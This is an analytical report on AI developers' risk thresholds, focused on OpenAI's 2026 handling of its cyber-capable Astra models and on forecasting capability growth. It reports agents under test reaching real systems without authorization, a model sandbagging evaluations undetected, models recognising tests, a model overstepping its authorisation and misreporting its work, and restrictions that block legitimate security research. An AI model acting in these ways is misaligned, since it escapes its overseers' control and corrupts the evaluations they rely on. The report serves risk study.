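In 2026, OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule for the first time. That year, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents under test had reached real systems without authorization. The timeline starts with OpenAI's response to one such incident, in July, which did not involve Astra.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
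| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold, along with many Astra workloads |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
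| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with advanced cybersecurity work open only to a group of testers |
| Late September | Held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Early November | Released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra, also at the Critical level, with tighter limits on cybersecurity help |

Between the September and November releases, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

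OpenAI already had Astra when it raised the alarm, so the lead time was zero at best. OpenAI says in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August, after a few days of results. The release came four weeks later, a much shorter interval than the eight-month response time in the running example.

One reason is that much of the work had started earlier. OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, when it first treated a model as High, and it had begun to harden its training systems after the July incident. In effect, the High level was an alarm set below the dangerous level, and it went off about seven months before Astra's release. The short delay is therefore better evidence for setting such an alarm than for relying on the release check alone. The "cannot rule out" rule also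 gained time, because it triggered the stricter controls 25 days before OpenAI felt able to say that Astra was Critical.

The case also shows that a developer can hold back some of a model's abilities from some users. OpenAI let a few testers use Astra for its most advanced security work and gave ordinary users a more restricted model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's limits on GPT-6.2 block some legitimate security research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks.

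It is harder to say whether the safeguards were good enough, because OpenAI made that judgement itself. When it tested attempts to get past them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, such as the classifiers that screen requests, have to stop the remaining 8.5%. A group of senior staff reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders, who also want to sell the model, make the final decision.

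### Harm that does not wait for release

In August, OpenAI went beyond delaying a launch and stopped training runs and internal work, because it thought the model could do damage before anyone outside had access to it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

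Testing is itself one of these risks. To find out whether a model can carry out an attack, evaluators usually switch off its safeguards and give it tools, so something could go wrong in each run. A developer that tests monthly instead of quarterly takes this risk three times as often. This is more a reason to contain tests better than to run fewer of them, but the safety of frequent testing depends on how secure the test environments are.

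Delays in detection matter here as well. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the July incident a week after it happened. OpenAI had been monitoring the runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. It has since widened the monitoring and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

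Barnett and Thiergart warn that even a test at the end of training may come too late if the model is misaligned. Companies can add earlier checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use and external release) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also mentions an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. These reviews mean that models are checked before the company's own staff use them, as well as before release, but no review comes before the research stage. While the model is still in training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring.

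A check that applies only at release would miss the period when some capabilities matter most. An AI system that speeds up AI research has most of its effect inside the company that builds it, and a company that keeps such a system to itself may gain more from it than one that sells it. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its High level for self-improvement, the first model it has publicly released at that level. Before expanding the model's internal use, it evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research systems and built a central system that can stop the model's tasks.

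### Theft and a mistaken clear

Holding a model back also depends on nobody stealing it. A thief who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gets the model without the classifiers and monitors the developer runs around it. Barnett and Thiergart note that experts believe determined states could currently steal frontier models, and that once the weights leak, attackers are on essentially the same footing as evaluators. Evaluators then lose the advantage they need over attackers, such as access to a version without safety training.

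Holding a model back is still much better than releasing it without safeguards. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% a month (an invented figure). Over an eight-month response time, the chance of at least one theft is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8%, whereas a release without safeguards would certainly make the capability available to everyone. But the thief would probably be a state, and one well-equipped attacker could do a lot of harm. OpenAI's security measures for Astra include encrypting its saved checkpoints.

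The release check also has to be right. If an alarm is set low, a developer that misses a capability in one round of testing may catch it in the next, before the model becomes dangerous. But if the developer wrongly clears a model at the release check, the model goes to users. A developer that discovers the mistake later can restrict a hosted model, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published. Mistakes are a particular worry if a model can recognise a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing, although only when researchers pushed it to. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. Neither finding means that the models hid anything from the tests that decided their release, but a clear result is weaker evidence when a model can recognise a test.

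### Rivals and commercial pressure

Even a perfectly secure company controls only its own models. If a competitor releases a model with the same capability three months later and without safeguards, holding the first model back gives the public three extra months. That may help a lot if defenders use the time to repair vulnerable systems, but it is less protection than the reply seems to imply.

Knowing this, companies may loosen their own rules. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it might do so if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but the strictness of OpenAI's release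 check would still depend partly on its least careful competitor.

InfoCom reports that OpenAI now cites its own training pause as an example of a costly choice made without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. OpenAI proposes shared standards to keep companies that take more precautions from falling behind. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to security incidents.

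When a developer holds models back, the gap between its best model and the one it sells grows with the response time and the speed of progress. In the running example, a developer that needs eight months to build safeguards always sells a model two doublings behind its best one, which can handle tasks only a quarter as long. A rival that doesn't wait could sell the stronger model immediately, which puts pressure on the developer to decide that its safeguards are ready or that the model was never over the threshold.

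The 2026 record is mixed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation or how it reported its work to users. A check for dangerous capabilities would not have caught either problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't show that commercial motives shortened the safety work, though they plausibly could have. The delays to Astra and its successors lasted between a few weeks and two months, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would accept a delay of eight months.

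## Forecasting with a latent scale and without one

A developer with a reliable forecast could have its safeguards ready when it finished training a model, and would rarely need to delay the model's release. Graded measures are meant to make such forecasts possible. Several groups have published trends for long enough that we can compare them with later results.

### The UK's cyber trend

AISI's record is especially useful because it measures hacking skill directly instead of inferring it from general ability. Its "narrow" tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security flaws. Experts have timed over a third of them, and AISI relies on expert estimates for the rest. From models' successes and failures, AISI estimates the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, much as METR does for software. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling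 every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which appeared in April, were well above both trends.

An illustration shows the size of the miss, though AISI itself published no such forecast. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, at 16 minutes. Suppose a government had wanted to know when a model would be as reliable on 8-hour tasks. That is a thirtyfold increase, or

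$$\log_2\frac{480}{16} \approx 4.9$$

doublings. At 8 months per doubling it takes 39 months, which puts the date at the end of 2028. At 4.7 months it takes 23, which puts it in late summer 2027. In fact, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or longer on every attempt, and Anthropic announced it in April 2026, just over six months after Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.5 always completed five of the six, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit on tokens.

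The illustration somewhat overstates the trend's error. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its time, so the best model needed less improvement. But even if the best model could already complete tasks four times as long, the 4.7-month trend would still have pointed to November 2026, seven months too late. Six tasks are also too few to prove that Mythos Preview was far beyond the 8-hour mark, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would complete all six about a quarter of the time.

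AISI had checked how much its estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In the illustration, that is a range of 20 to 25 months, but the actual figure was about six months. The check measured how well the past data determined the slope, but it could not account for a change in the slope, which caused the forecast error.

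A government that needed eight months to prepare would therefore have had no reason to start in February 2026, when the better of the two estimates still left it 18 months. But the graded series moved the forecast 16 months earlier between November and February, while a pass-fail test at 8 hours would still have shown "clear". AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and writes that the evidence doesn't show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold".

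AISI's tasks are now too easy to measure further progress. The longest takes 12 hours, and the newest models complete nearly all the long ones, so the upper error bounds on their time horizons are very high. AISI can calculate these time horizons only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are too high for the calculation to work. As of 25 November 2026, AISI's list of posts showed no newer estimate of the doubling time.

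The token limit also affects the forecast. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a similar study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Raising the limit therefore added about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate. AISI says that recent models gain disproportionately from higher token limits, so a fixed limit probably makes the trend look slower than it is.

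### Software horizons and the Epoch index

AISI calculates from METR's results on software tasks that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. So Mythos Preview broke the cyber trend but barely changed the software one. Its improvement may have been concentrated in hacking, in which case a developer watching only a general measure would have missed it. Or METR's tasks may have been too easy to show the improvement, since Anterola and colleagues judged the measure close to saturation by May 2026.

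METR's earlier figures allow a rough check. Its 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes. At four months per doubling, the best model 73 days later should have had a horizon of about 7.3 hours. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that day. The trend again underestimated the next model, but this is weak evidence because the difference is well within the error bars and METR had enlarged its task set in the meantime.

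METR published a new version of its chart in November 2026 in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that capabilities are rising quickly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

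This matters for the threshold on automated research, because much research consists of such judgements. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what models can do in real research. His main evidence is that the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time in the company's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Staff may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold that figure down. Still, the comparison is good reason to think a horizon measured on tasks with checkable answers will reach a research threshold before the real capability does. That error would lead a developer to do some early and unnecessary work on safeguards, whereas the error in the cyber trend would have left it unprepared.

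Epoch's general index produces a similar rate by a different route. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' scores had risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They convert a capability score $C$ into a time horizon in minutes with

$$\text{horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58},$$

so the horizon doubles every $12\ln 2/(3.69 \times 0.55) \approx 4.1$ months. They extended the trend by three years and got a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 weeks to 30. The ends of that interval are about 3.5 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress, even on the assumption that the trend continues unchanged. They call the forecast naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend.

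Ho and colleagues made their forecast in October 2025, and the trend appears to have steepened soon afterwards. METR later found that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, and 1.4 times as fast when it included every developer's models. If growth continued at 1.4 times the old rate, three years of forecast progress would take about 26 months, and models would reach the score forecast for October 2028 in December 2027. The two indices use different benchmarks, so this date is only an illustration.

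The table applies each published doubling time to the thirtyfold increase from the cyber example.

| Measure | Doubling time (months) | Months for a thirtyfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, AISI, November 2025 estimate | 8 | 39 |
| Cyber, AISI, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 | 23 |
| Cyber, Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 | 48 |
| Cyber, Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 | 28 |
| Software, METR's 80% horizon without Mythos Preview | 4.2 | 21 |
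| General index, Ho and colleagues | 4.1 | 20 |

Forecasters who start from recent data get shorter times, but no forecast is nearly as short as the six months it took to get from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview. That gap is a reason to use a doubling time well below the best estimate when sizing a buffer.

### Thresholds set as a rate of progress

Some thresholds can't be stated without a graded scale. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it causes a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

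Saying that progress is twice as fast requires deciding when two gains are the same size. Suppose a model's time horizon doubles every four months, growing from 1 hour to 8 in the first year and from 8 to 64 in the second. It gains 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second, so progress measured in hours becomes eight times faster. Measured in doublings, progress stays constant at three per year. A pass-fail record can't settle which description is right because it doesn't measure gains.

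OpenAI's wording gives an example instead of a unit, but a scale can still help check it. Ho and colleagues score o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51. At 0.55 units a year, that gain takes about 22 weeks. A fifth of that is a little over four weeks, close to the four weeks OpenAI gives as an example of the faster pace.

Anterola and colleagues turn the three companies' wordings into one rule, under which a company crosses the threshold if its progress has been at least five times faster than its historical trend over at least three months. They treat this as equivalent to Anthropic's doubling in the extra progress it implies. Five times the usual rate for three months produces 15 months of progress, and double the usual rate for a year produces 24 months of progress, so both put the company 12 months ahead of the trend.

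They then apply the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using the index scores in Anthropic's documentation for the model. They use the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the historical trend.

| Comparison | Gain (points) | Days | Points per year | Multiple of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (trend) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
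| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

Only the comparison with Opus 4.5 spans the required three months. In the 134 days it covers, Anthropic's models gained as many points as they had earlier gained in 357, so progress was 2.66 times as fast. That is well below the limit of 5, so Mythos Preview didn't cross it. To cross, it would have needed a score of about 175 instead of 161. Anterola and colleagues took the scores from a PDF and warn that they are imprecise, but if each of the four scores behind the 2.66 were wrong by a point, the multiple would still be between 2.1 and 3.4.

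The scale also shows how far Anthropic had moved toward the threshold. Mythos Preview was about seven months (223 days) ahead of the old trend, and the rule implies a threshold of 12 months. A pass-fail result of "not crossed" would not have shown this.

But the rule can't give advance warning. Anterola and colleagues call it "backward-looking", because developers achieved the gain in each new model before that model was available to help with research. They think this makes the threshold conservative, and so suitable as a minimum that every company could accept. For a developer that needs time to respond, it is a serious weakness. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and its progress becomes five times faster halfway between two releases. The next release reflects a month and a half at each rate, so the measured multiple is 3, which is too low to trigger the rule. The multiple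 reaches 5 at the following release, four and a half months after the change, when the company has already made nearly two years of progress at the old rate. The delay is longer if outsiders have to use release dates, because companies have their models before they release them. Anterola and colleagues also note that a company could postpone a release to stay under the limit.

In its version, Anthropic tries to avoid the delay by counting a doubling that it observes "or expect[s]". This makes the threshold forward-looking, but it requires a forecast.

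### Close to the line at Anthropic

A 2026 review of Anthropic shows how hard it is to apply such a threshold even with a scale. METR's staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to results from unreleased models. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2.

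Choices in the analysis affect the estimate as much as chance does. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative methods gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. METR also cautioned that the index consists of easily checked tasks and might exaggerate real improvement. Its overall judgement was "about twice", though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

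In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) describes how Anthropic reduced a similar estimate to a pass-fail result. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, which readers of the public statement couldn't distinguish from 1.2.

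People who saw the same evidence also disagreed about where the threshold lay. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought from reading the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met a few days later, based on the models it expected to build.

Outsiders can't check any of this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the details would show competitors how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but it means that, for now, mainly the company itself can measure a threshold that was designed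 to be measurable and to restrain it.

### Expert panels, computing power and past dates

A developer that distrusts latent scales can ask people for forecasts instead. In one survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe. The experts' median was 0.3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The institute then asked them to suppose that AI had matched a top team of experts on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology. The experts' median rose to 1.5% and the superforecasters' to 0.7%.

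The panel attached a level of risk to an event that testers can observe, without placing the test on any scale. A score on Epoch's index can't give that level of risk. The panel's answers are still opinions about something that has never happened, and the two groups' answers differed by a factor of two.

Panels are less accurate at forecasting dates and rates. AISI, for example, made a wrong prediction about its hardest cyber range. According to thezvi, before METR's team examined Anthropic, they hadn't expected AI to speed up research substantially. Insiders can instead overestimate the speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. All these people could see the published trends, so their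 record isn't independent evidence against graded measures either.

Forecasters can also extrapolate from training compute, which they don't have to infer from test results. A developer knows how large a training run will be before it starts, so this method can give warning of a model that doesn't exist yet. To turn an amount of compute into a date for a capability, though, forecasters need an earlier model that had the capability, and they have to allow for better methods.

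With invented numbers, suppose a rival's model became dangerous with ten times the compute of a developer's largest run, and the developer's runs grow fivefold each year. The developer will reach that amount in $\ln 10/\ln 5 \approx 1.43$ years, or 17 months. If better methods also halve the compute required every six months, effective compute grows twentyfold a year and the developer reaches the dangerous level in 9 months. A forecaster who ignored better methods would expect this 8 months too late, an error as long as the whole response time in the running example. Ho and colleagues estimate how fast methods improve, but they use their capability scale to do it, so a compute forecast that corrects for better methods may also need the scale.

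A forecaster who tracked only training compute would have made the same error with Anthropic, missing its recent speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of it.

The dates of past crossings are a third source, and a good one for predicting when open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will match closed ones. AISI compared open and closed models that perform similarly on its cyber tests and found that the leading open models trailed by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Lyptus similarly estimates a lag of 5.7 months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so if the lag holds, defenders can expect a downloadable model of similar hacking ability between January and April 2027. This forecast requires only a way to tell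 when two models do equally well on the same tests.

Since the lag has been shrinking, a forecaster should probably favour the early end of the range. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps of April 2026, and it is uncertain whether the gap will keep narrowing. The method also can't forecast when the first model in the world will reach a threshold, because there is no earlier crossing to count from.

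The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for forecasts but does not require a latent scale. In its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to define tiers of risk and to estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest tier they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A developer could meet this duty with an expert panel, but would have more trouble explaining its estimate if the only evidence was a series of pass-fail tests that had all cleared its models.

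### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a formula that estimates the uplift from an existing model using its benchmark scores. To estimate when uplift will reach a dangerous level, a forecaster would first have to predict the benchmark scores of future models and then apply the formula, so the forecast would include the errors of both steps.

Unlike a latent scale, this approach gives a result in units that matter, such as "people with the model did twice as well", so a developer can state the threshold directly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest separate predictors for each danger, such as biology exams for biological weapons and exploit-writing tests for hacking, which avoids relying on a single general ability.

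The difficulty is that the human trials are noisy. Among the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list, the documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports an uplift of 2.1 on a task of drafting weapons plans. A later trial of the same kind found an uplift of 1.5 for that model, which wasn't statistically significant. At a limit of 2, only a formula fitted to the first trial would raise an alarm.

Figures that Anterola and colleagues collected show how such a formula can fail on the next model. Claude Opus 4 scored about 35% on a virology test and gave an uplift of 1.82 in an expert trial. Opus 4.5 scored about 38% and gave 1.97. A straight line through these two points rises by 0.05 for each percentage point. Opus 4.6 scored about 42%, so the line predicts an uplift of 2.17, above Anthropic's preset signal of 2. But evaluators judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Two points are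 far too few for a serious formula, and the trials were small. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test and held back, in which case the line may have been closer to the truth than the trial was.

### Distance, rate and error bars

The disadvantage of forecasting without a scale is easiest to see between tests. In the running example, the developer's best model manages 17-hour tasks at month 6 and the danger begins at 40 hours. With a scale, the developer knows that 1.2 doublings remain and expects the crossing at month 10.9. A panel forecasting without a scale might name nearly the same month. Now suppose the month-9 reading is 35 hours instead of the expected 28.5. The developer can see that the pace has risen to a doubling every 2.9 months, and moves the expected crossing to the middle of month 9. The panel learns only that the model passed again, so it can't measure the error in its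 own forecast, which was just as large.

A panel can partly check its main forecast by also forecasting smaller events on the way, such as when a model will first solve a particular hacking range. If several of these events happen earlier than forecast, that suggests the main forecast is too late. As with a ladder of precursors, though, the panel has to guess how many months earlier the main forecast should be.

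With a scale, the developer can also put error bars on each measurement and judge whether a rise from one model to the next could be chance. A panel's range of dates reflects its members' uncertainty and disagreement, and repeating the tests won't narrow it. But a panel can consider information that a fitted curve leaves out. AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months described models it had already tested, and an expert who had heard that the next one had improved unusually fast could reasonably have named a much earlier date.
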